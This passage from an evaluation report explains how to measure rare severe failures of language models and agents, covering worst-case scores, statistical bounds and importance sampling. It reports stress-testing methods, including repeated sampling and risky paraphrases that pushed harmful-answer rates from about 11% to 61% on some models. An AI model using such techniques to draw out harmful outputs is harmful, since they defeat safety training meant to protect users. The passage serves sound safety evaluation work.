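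*Cura 1T* also gives an example of an average rising while some results got much worse. One round of training raised the model's score from 0.503 to 0.601 on HealthBench Professional, a 2026 version for clinical work, and from 0.222 to 0.332 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. But scores on a degraded subset fell by 0.252 on Professional and 0.508 on Hard, and the developers reversed the round. If they chose the subset because its scores had fallen, chance probably explains some of the decline, since a few scores fall whenever anyone repeats a noisy test. Still, a developer who looked only at the averages would have kept the change.

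Other later results contain less information about worst cases. OpenAI's main comparisons on HealthBench Professional average eight responses per example, which makes the scores more stable but hides the lowest ones. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health, with one response from each model per conversation. The top five models were statistically tied, with scores from 0.610 to 0.627, so the choice between them could reasonably depend on their worst responses, which this test can't compare.

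The results also show a problem with using the rubric for worst-of-k. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 refused to answer in 10 of the 610 conversations, and these empty responses scored near or below zero. A refusal can harm someone who needs help, but it is usually less dangerous than confident bad advice, which might score higher because it meets some of the criteria. The worst-of-k score could then come from the refusal instead of the more dangerous advice.

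### Reliability of AI agents

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by browsing the web, editing files or issuing refunds. Rabanser and colleagues break the reliability of agents into four dimensions:

- *Consistency* is how similar the results, steps and costs are when an agent repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is how much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
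- *Predictability* is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- *Safety* covers how often an agent breaks its rules and how serious the violations are.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One test, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team also gave the agents reworded instructions and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

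Accuracy rose steadily on both tests over the 24 months. The overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Stated confidence became more accurate on average, but agents improved little at giving the same result twice. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs.

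Some of this gap may come from how the team built the score. Most models were already close to the maximum on tool failures and format changes, which make up two-thirds of the robustness score, so these parts had little room to improve. This doesn't explain the results for consistency, which was low enough to improve a great deal.

High consistency isn't always good. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, so the score reaches 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on every task gets 0.64, while one that always fails the same tenth of its tasks and always succeeds on the rest gets 1. Rabanser and colleagues regard failures that recur on the same tasks as easier to manage, which is reasonable if someone finds them before users do.

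They left safety out of the overall score because averaging it with the other dimensions would hide rare catastrophes. They report it separately as 1 minus an expected severity score, in which low, medium and high-severity violations count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Recent models broke the rules on τ-bench less often than older ones, and high-severity violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong refunds or charges. But 26 tasks attempted five times give only 130 runs, and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has about a 12% chance of appearing in them. The results are much better evidence about common violations than about rare severe ones.

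### Disagreement about weights

One objection is that severity weights are value judgements. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for having people assign points without a transparent rationale for why one item matters more than another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, also found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether a response met a criterion. HealthBench's developers list risk tolerance and perceived severity among the causes.

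The choice of weights can easily change which model looks better. In Rabanser and colleagues' safety score, a high-severity violation counts four times as much as a low-severity one. With that ratio, model D's expected penalty would be 0.001 × 1 + 0.0001 × 4 = 0.0014, far below model C's 0.02. The score also depends on where the boundaries between severity classes fall. The study instructs its judge to place exposure of personal data in the "high" class, but the scoring formula converts that part of the scale to medium, with a weight of 0.5.

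An unweighted score still involves a judgement, because it treats all errors as equally bad. A more useful response is to find the weight at which the ranking changes. Models C and D tie when a severe failure counts 190 times as much as a minor one, since 0.001 × 1 + 0.0001 × 190 = 0.02. People who disagree about whether a lethal dose is 1,000 or 1,000,000 times as bad as a misspelling can still agree that model D is worse. If reasonable people disagree about which side of the tie the right weight is on, the evaluator can publish the rate of each class of error and let buyers apply their own weights.

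Medical evidence can settle some disagreements about what belongs in a rubric. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) checked the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional against authoritative guidelines and found support for 881 of 985, or 89%. However, the guidelines rarely determine how many points a criterion should carry.

### Noise in the lowest score

Another objection is that worst-of-k partly measures the judge's mistakes. Random grading errors tend to cancel in an average, but the lowest score is likely to be one the judge set too low. Suppose 16 responses are equally good and the judge's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average will still be about right, but the lowest score will typically be about 0.18 too low. A standard deviation of 0.11 would be enough to produce a drop of 0.20, like o3's, even though the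 responses are equally good.

Judges can disagree about single responses even when they rank models alike. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, two language models labelled responses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They agreed on only 51.6% of the labels, yet their rankings of the tested models had a correlation of 0.916. Flathers and colleagues' three judges also ranked models almost identically, although one was noticeably more lenient. These rankings used averages, so they aren't evidence that the judges would agree on which response was worst.

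Replacing a few strict graders probably wouldn't reduce disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their labels. The physicians agreed more about clearly good or bad responses than about borderline ones, which is encouraging for detecting severe failures. But the study measured both quality and disagreement from the same labels, so some of that pattern was unavoidable. Disagreement on emergency referrals, where mistakes can be very serious, was 25.8%, a little above average.

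Noise matters less when the responses differ in true quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11, because variances add. The expected drop at worst-of-16 is then about 0.20, and the judge's errors account for only 0.02 of it. An evaluator can estimate these errors by having the judge grade the same responses several times.

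Grading the lowest-scoring response again gives a further check on the worst response's quality. If the judge's errors are independent and average zero, then on average the first score underestimates that quality and the second overestimates it, because the lowest-scoring response may not be the worst one.

This fails if the judge repeats its mistakes. Flathers and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero to make the verdicts reproducible, and a judge run that way will usually make the same error again. A different judge may catch the error, or a physician can read the lowest-scoring responses.

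## How many clean outputs does it take to rule out a rare failure?

No number of clean outputs can show that a model never fails, but a clean test puts an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit is easy to calculate if the outputs are independent, which in practice means the evaluator draws a new query at random from the stated population for each output.

### Zero failures

If the failure rate is p, each output is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent outputs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

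(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3/n approximation to the 95% upper limit on the failure rate works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 clean outputs, it gives 0.3%, and the exact limit is 0.299%. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million clean outputs.

The 95% means that if evaluators used this method on many models, the limit would be at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. The probability that this particular model's failure rate is under the limit need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test.

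A small test can easily miss a rare failure. Model D in the earlier scoring example fails severely once in 10,000 outputs, so a test of 1,000 outputs has only a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of containing a severe failure. The test would need about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of containing one.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid robot trained to stand without falling. The robot fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so random testing needed over 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. That was more attempts than the team had used to train it. The team also compared 50 versions of the robot from different points in training. Random testing found no falls in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36.

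### One or more failures

When a test does contain failures, the standard exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which that number or more would. For 10 failures in 10,000 outputs, the interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors gives 0.04% to 0.16%, which is too low at both ends. With zero failures, the shortcut gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that failures are impossible.

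The 3/n rule puts all of the 5% error on one side, because a clean test has no use for a lower limit. On the same one-sided basis, each failure makes it more expensive to show that the rate is below one in a million:

| Failures in the test | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million |

The evaluator has to choose the number of outputs in advance, because someone who keeps adding outputs until the limit looks acceptable will pass bad models more than 5% of the time.

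### Many outputs from few queries

Repeated samples of one query are not independent evidence about other queries. If a model answers one question cleanly 10,000 times, the limit of 0.03% applies only to the risk of failure on that question. Paraphrases have much the same problem. Fifty rewordings of a question about paracetamol doses all depend on the same facts, so a model that gets one right will probably get most of the others right. Angell and colleagues sampled over three million outputs, but these cover only 313 requests, each answered 10,000 times.

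Suppose an evaluator draws 20 queries at random, samples each 150 times and gets 3,000 clean outputs. Putting 3,000 into the formula gives a limit of 0.1%. But if some queries fail every time and the rest never do, 149 of the 150 samples of each query add no information, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 14%.

The 14% limit holds however the failures are spread across queries. A query with risk R gives 150 clean outputs with probability (1 − R)^150, which is at most 1 − R. The average of this probability over queries is therefore at most 1 − p, where p is the average risk, so the chance that all 20 queries produce only clean outputs is at most (1 − p)^20. An evaluator who doesn't know how the failures are spread should therefore use the number of queries in the formula, not the number of outputs.

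If some outputs fail, the evaluator can compute the share of failed outputs for each query. The estimated failure rate is the mean of these shares, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of queries. Suppose a test has 1,000 queries with ten outputs each, and 100 of the 10,000 outputs fail. Treating the outputs as independent gives an interval of 0.81% to 1.21%. If all the failures came from ten queries that failed every time, the test amounts to ten failures in 1,000 queries, and the exact interval is 0.48% to 1.83%.

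Most cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe them with the *design effect*, 1 + (r − 1)ρ, where r is the number of outputs per query and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same query. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent outputs. With ten outputs per query and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 10,000 outputs are equivalent to about 5,300 independent ones.

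The standard error is unreliable when only a few queries have failures. A safer method is to count a query as failed if any of its outputs failed, then compute the exact upper limit for the share of failed queries. The failure rate can't be higher than that share, though it may be much lower if most of the failed queries failed only once.

For a fixed number of outputs, one output from each of many queries gives the most precise estimate of the failure rate. Likewise, if several queries come from one user or hospital, the evaluator should treat that user or hospital as the unit. Evaluators still need repeated outputs per query for measures such as all-k success.

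### Graded losses

Many evaluators score severity on a scale instead of sorting outputs into failures and clean ones. The 3/n rule still works if "failure" means a severity score higher than any in the test. After 10,000 independent outputs, an evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of outputs have a severity score above the highest one observed.

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, extend this idea to the whole range of losses. They sort the n observed losses from smallest to largest and, for each position in the list, calculate a lower limit on the share of all outputs whose loss is no larger than the loss at that position. These limits are called *distribution-free* because they depend only on the position and on n, not on the distribution of losses. They are set so that all of them hold at once with 95% confidence.

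From these limits the evaluator can calculate an upper bound on the mean loss, value at risk or CVaR. Because the limits hold simultaneously, the evaluator can choose between these measures after seeing the data. Comparing several models or settings loosens the bounds, since the method divides the permitted 5% chance of error between them. With 20 candidates, for example, the upper bound on the failure rate of a candidate with no failures in n outputs rises from about 3/n to about 6/n.

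The bounds on the mean and on CVaR also require a largest possible loss, which the evaluator has to choose because the test can't determine it. A test of 10,000 outputs can't rule out that 0.03% of outputs are worse than any in the test, so the calculation has to assign those outputs the maximum loss. If all 10,000 had zero loss and the maximum is 1,000, the expected loss could still be 0.0003 × 1,000 = 0.3, about three times model D's. With a maximum of 1,000,000 it could be 300, and with no maximum there is no bound.

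These bounds can also be loose. In one image-recognition experiment, Snell and colleagues' best method guaranteed an average CVaR of at most 0.419, when the measured value was 0.207. An older method, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, guaranteed only that it was at most 0.971. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that the 2022 approach often overestimates risk. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but it can make a good model fail a requirement.

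*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to chatbots. It compared 20 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a language model, on 3,500 queries. A program scored each response's toxicity from 0 to 1. The target was 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses would score 0.05 or lower. The prompt with the best average helpfulness missed this target, and its response at the 92.5th percentile for toxicity suggested sabotaging a roller coaster with a bomb. The prompt that the method selected met the target, and with it the model refused the same request.

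This is an improvement over choosing by the average, but the guarantee allows 7.5% of responses to be arbitrarily toxic. Even if none of the 3,500 responses had exceeded 0.05, the test could have supported a guarantee for only about 99.8% of responses, because 6/3,500 is about 0.2%. The loss also has a maximum only because the toxicity scale stops at 1, so a response that gets someone killed and one that is merely vile could both score close to 1.

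All these bounds assume that future queries come from the same population as the test queries, and they can fail when that isn't true. Zollo and colleagues used ordinary queries to calculate an upper bound of 0.00078 on the median toxicity of one prompt's responses. On queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers, the median was 0.00083, which exceeded the bound.

To correct the bound, they then trained a classifier to estimate how much more common each query was among the hostile queries than among the ordinary ones, and used these estimates to select ordinary queries that resembled the hostile set. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held but was about 19 times the true value. The correction assumes that only the mix of queries changes, and it can't help with queries that never appear in the original data. It also discards data. If some type of query is 100 times as common in deployment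 as in the test, the method keeps only about one test query in 100, which leaves 400 of 40,000.

### Software for aircraft and reactors

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago in software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Extrapolating from data on six programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

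Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Chatbots are closer to this case than flight controls are, since developers can run thousands of queries in parallel, and generating three million outputs is feasible. But Butler and Finelli also point out that someone has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the test. At one minute per output, judging three million outputs would take a person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A service with a billion queries a day would need a failure rate below one in a billion to average less than one severe failure a day, and showing that takes three billion judged outputs.

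Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief about the failure rate with the test results. For an observer who starts with no idea of the rate, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing. By the same reasoning, a model that has produced a million clean outputs has an even chance of at least one failure in the next million.

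Developers could try to avoid the problem by combining systems. If a model and a separate safety filter each fail once in 10,000 cases, and they fail independently, both fail on the same case once in 100 million, and 30,000 clean cases are enough to check each one. But the failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program received a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. A model and a filter trained on similar data could easily fail on the same inputs, and measuring how often they do so at such low rates takes as much testing as before.

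Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a system must be more reliable than that, engineers have to add separate protection. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

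### Adding prior evidence

Evaluators usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know how its developers built it, how similar systems performed or what someone has proved about its design. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues for treating confidence in dependability claims formally, because some uncertainty is inevitable and expert judgement will continue to matter. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

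Strong prior evidence can help a great deal. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a model's failure rate is below one in a million and has no view about the remaining 1%. Before any test, a cautious evaluator has to allow a 1% chance that the model always fails, so the chance of failure on the next output could be about 1%. After 3,000 clean outputs, such a high failure rate is no longer plausible, and the chance of failure on the next output falls to about two in a million, even under the least favourable assumption about the remaining 1%. Without the expert's belief, the same 3,000 outputs would support an upper limit on the failure rate of only one in 1,000.

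Almost all of that improvement comes from the expert's 99%, so the dispute is whether anyone can justify that number. Littlewood and Strigini doubt it even for conventional software. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer who started with no view of the method would give the next one an 11/12 probability of success. That figure also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and they point out that no convincing measure of similarity exists. They conclude that combining a good record with a clean test raises confidence only modestly.

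The reply is even weaker for generative models. A conventional program can be entirely free of faults, and *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* studies how to reason conservatively about the chance that it is. A language model sampled in the usual way gives every token some probability, so every harmful text has some chance of appearing. Cutting off the least likely tokens removes some of these texts, but an evaluator would have to show that none of the remaining texts is a severe failure. The prior belief therefore has to be that the failure rate is extremely small, and it's hard to see what evidence short of an enormous test could support that.

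A good record with one version of a model is also poor evidence about the next, so strictly the count of clean outputs restarts whenever the model changes. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can build trust through small improvements, provided that the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. But retraining a neural network can change millions of its internal numbers, and nobody can yet reliably predict how each change will affect its behaviour. Whisper's invented text fell sharply between two dates in 2023, apparently because of an update, and another update could just as well have increased it.

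Prior evidence is more convincing for a simple program placed around the model. If software blocks every prescription above a fixed dose, engineers can inspect and test that rule by conventional methods, however the model behaves. They still have to make sure every prescription passes through the check, and the rule won't block a dangerous drug at a permitted dose.

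## How can a failure be measured when ordinary sampling almost never shows it?

Plain sampling takes millions of outputs to measure a one-in-a-million failure because almost every output is fine. An evaluator who can modify the model can use fewer outputs by altering a copy so that it fails often, collecting failures from the copy, and correcting for how much more likely the alteration made each one. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*, and the altered copy is the *proposal model*.

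### Importance sampling

The correction is possible because a language model gives an exact probability to any text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a fixed query, let p(x) be the probability of output x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the proposal model. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls x a severe failure, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator takes four steps:

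1. Draw k outputs from the proposal model.
2. Have the judge label each one.
3. Give each failure the weight p(x)/q(x).
4. Add up the weights and divide by k.

estimate = (1/k) × sum over the k outputs of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

If the proposal model produces a particular failure 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true query-level risk. The proposal model produces x with probability q(x), and x adds h(x) × p(x)/q(x) to the sum. Multiplying this contribution by its probability cancels q(x) and leaves h(x) × p(x). Summing over all possible outputs gives the probability that the original model fails. The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero for every failure the original model can produce.

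Suppose the original model fails once in a million outputs and the proposal model once in ten, and every failure has the same weight, 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. A thousand outputs from the proposal model will contain about 100 failures, so the original model's estimated failure rate will be about 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000 = 10⁻⁶. The number of failures has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the relative error is just under 10%. Plain sampling would need about 110 million outputs to be this precise.

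Now suppose the failure has two equally likely forms, such as a lethal dose stated in milligrams or in tablets, and the proposal model produces only the milligram form. It still fails once in ten outputs, but each failure now has a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁷/0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true risk. The evaluator can't detect this from the data, because they still see about 100 failures with identical weights and still calculate a relative error of about 10%.

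In practice the proposal model usually keeps some small chance of producing the missing form of failure. If that chance is the same as in the original model, the estimate is unbiased, but only because about one run in 2,000 contains such a failure. That failure has a weight of 1, which makes that run's estimate about 1,000 times too high. In the other runs, the estimate is about half the true risk.

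However poor the proposal model is, the estimate is never negative and its average is never above the true risk, so the estimate exceeds 20 times the true risk in at most one run in 20. An evaluator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true risk is at least a twentieth of the estimate. But someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know that the risk isn't much higher than the estimate, and there is no matching guarantee of that.

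### Rare outputs from random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gave the problem its current form and introduced a test with known answers. A program generates random inputs, and the task is to estimate how often the model picks a particular next token. The model always picks its most probable token, so the only randomness is in the input. The inputs included hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and English words in random order.

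The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually miss the target.

They tested four methods. Two are versions of importance sampling, which search for inputs that raise the model's score for the target token. The other two extrapolate from ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the model's final internal activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 real samples into about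 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

Both versions of importance sampling beat QLD. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

Importance sampling still depends on finding failures, and Wu and Hilton give an example where it can't. Suppose a model outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code used in cryptography. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. But treating the hash as random gives a good estimate without any search. This is one reason Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD, even though QLD gave worse results.

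### Harmful answers from safety-trained models

Angell and colleagues kept the query fixed and studied the randomness in the model's answers, which is closer to what a chatbot user faces. With repeated sampling, all five of their models gave harmful answers to many more of the 313 requests:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
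| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even Olmo-3-7B, which gave only one harmful answer under greedy decoding, gave at least one to 56 of the requests when sampled repeatedly. But this measure counts a request that led to one harmful answer the same as one that led to 5,000. To separate such cases, the team estimated each request's query-level risk.

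They built proposal models by shifting each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. A stronger shift produces more failures, but it also makes the text less like the original model's, so the weights vary more. They could limit this variation by blending the altered model with the original. They chose the settings on a tenth of the requests, using a criterion that favours stable estimates.

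With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall than ordinary sampling does, and say that about 500 are enough to estimate a risk of around one in 10,000.

However, the comparison excludes every request whose plain samples contained no harmful answer. These make up 26% of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B, and importance sampling would be most useful for them. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated risk was five in a trillion, which supports a lower limit of about 0.25 in a trillion by the one-twentieth rule. If all 10,000 plain samples for that request were harmless, the upper limit is about 0.03%, over a billion times higher, and the true risk could be anywhere between the two.

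The approach also worked on milder faults. The team tested two models on 20 questions designed to invite flattery and 20 designed to invite invented facts, such as one about the mating habits of a nonexistent tree octopus. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

Rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude. The team asked xAI's language model Grok-3 for 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 313 requests, and it produced them for 309. For each of 100 of these requests, the team drew 100 plain samples with the original wording and 100 with the paraphrase that had the highest estimated risk. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and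 from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

Some increase was inevitable, because the riskiest of 25 wordings is usually riskier than one not selected for risk. But the result is good evidence for the estimates, since plain sampling confirmed that the paraphrases estimated to be risky were dangerous.

An estimate for a single wording can be misleading because risk can vary widely between wordings. If one wording in 25 has a risk of 10% and the others have a risk of one in a million, the average risk is 0.4%, but an evaluator who tested only one wording would probably miss nearly all of it. Estimating the risk of many wordings avoids this problem, and an evaluator can also use those estimates to forecast the risk of the worst query in a larger deployment.

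### Events as rare as one in a billion

Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the bad behaviour to build the proposal model and some failures to tune it. For extremely rare failures, an evaluator may have neither. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the proposal model on a substitute score, which they can compute even when the event never happens. If the event is a certain word appearing in the output, the score is that word's log-probability averaged across positions. A penalty, whose strength adjusts automatically during training, keeps the proposal model's token probabilities close to the original's.

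They also show what makes an estimate imprecise. For N outputs from the proposal model,

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

r is how often the proposal model produces the event. D measures how unevenly the model has raised the probabilities of the event's forms, and is zero if it has raised them all by the same factor. In the earlier example with equal weights, r is 0.1, D is 0 and N is 1,000, so the error is 9.5% of the true risk. When the proposal model leaves one of two forms at its original probability, D is about 50,000 and the error is about 22 times the true risk.

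The training process can't reliably measure D because it uses only the proposal model's outputs. If a form is missing from those outputs, D appears small. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. Their penalty limits how strongly the proposal model concentrates on the forms it has found, but can't recover forms that the substitute score misses.

The team tested the method on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. The outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long. Most of the 319 events were a single token appearing somewhere in the output, with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

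When the failure is the appearance of a target token, every output helps estimate its probability, even if the token never appears. At each position, the model gives a probability that the next token is the target. Adding these probabilities until the target appears or the output ends gives an unbiased estimate of the failure probability. For the rarest events reported on GPT-2 Small at 50 tokens and Gemma-2 at 10 tokens, the reference values computed this way had standard errors of about 1%.

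Yang and colleagues measure accuracy by how many factors of ten separate an estimate from the truth. They run the method repeatedly and report the 95th percentile of this error. A value of 1 means 95% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth, and an estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. They avoid relative squared error because it penalizes underestimates too little, since an estimate of zero has an error of 1 while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81.

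For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 samples to reach an error of 1 on events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Each event also needs its own proposal model, trained on 38,400 outputs. Even with training included, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at every accuracy level plotted.

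The gains were smaller for more complicated events. The method was at most 35 times as efficient as plain sampling when three given tokens had to appear in a set order, and at most 11 times as efficient when they could appear in any order. Even the rarest of these events had a probability above one in a million, which explains part of the difference. For common events, training takes more computation than it saves. Estimating the probability of one three-token sequence, about one in 390, took roughly 59 times as much computation with this method as with plain sampling.

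The team also tried a method that Dorman and colleagues published earlier in 2026, which explores possible texts by making a series of small random changes. In this test it never found an event rarer than about one in 100,000.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* doesn't use a proposal model. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities:

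probability of the event = P(reaching level 1) × P(reaching level 2, given level 1) × … × P(the event, given the last level)

Suppose there are six steps, and a tenth of the cases pass each one. The product of the six pass rates is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 cases at each step and independent errors, the relative error is about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million cases to achieve the same relative error.

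The software starts with ordinary random cases and scores each by how close it is to the event. It sets a cutoff that removes the lowest-scoring cases, then copies the remaining ones to restore the original number. It changes each copy at random, in a way that is consistent with the original probabilities and never lowers the copy's score below the cutoff. Without these changes, later rounds would contain many duplicates of a few early cases. The software repeats these steps with higher cutoffs until the cutoff reaches the event.

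Small random changes are hard to make in text because replacing one word can change the meaning completely. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) instead make them to the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token. This activity is a list of numbers that can be varied smoothly. The score is how far the target token is ahead of or behind the strongest competing token.

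To determine which changes are realistic, the method fits a statistical distribution to the activity that ordinary inputs produce. The estimate therefore applies to the fitted distribution, which may be wrong in the tails. Some of the activity the method finds may not correspond to any real text. Splitting can also miss a form of the event if the cases that lead to it score badly at the early levels and the random changes don't find it later.

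### Scoring the estimates

Parulekar and Liu compared splitting with Wu and Hilton's methods on the same tiny models and found that the ranking depended on how they scored errors. Ordinary squared error is almost useless for such small probabilities, because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸. Wu and Hilton had used the *Itakura–Saito loss*, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate:

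loss = (true / estimate) − ln(true / estimate) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the methods tested often returned zero. The researchers avoided infinite losses by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice.

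When Parulekar and Liu left out the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD became the main competitor to splitting. Much of importance sampling's earlier lead over QLD therefore probably came from the adjustment.

They also wanted a *proper* score, meaning one that rewards a method for reporting its average estimate when it is uncertain. Suppose a method assigns equal odds to the true probability being one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The chance of failure on the next run is then the average, about one in 200,000. A score based on squared error in the logarithm would instead reward the method for reporting one in ten million, which is about 50 times too low.

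Their own score adds up a penalty for every probability t between the true probability and the estimate. The penalty at t is its distance from the true probability, divided by (t + ε)^α. The small constant ε keeps the total penalty finite when the estimate is zero. With α = 1.5, the ε they used for that α, and a true probability of one in a billion, an estimate of zero is penalized about ten times as much as an estimate wrong by a factor of ten. The exponent α sets the balance between overestimates and underestimates. At 1.5, errors by the same factor in either direction receive about the same penalty, and higher values penalize underestimates more.

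With α at 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α at 2, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures may well prefer a method that overestimates, even if it causes more false alarms.

Parulekar and Liu also weight each event by a power of its true probability to stop common events from dominating the average. This weighting can make the score improper. When α is 1.5, for example, the unsure method would again do best by reporting one in ten million. The problem disappears at α = 2, where every event has the same weight.

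The reference probabilities are also noisy for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion random inputs, so the reference estimate has a standard error of about 48%.

### Applying this to deployed models

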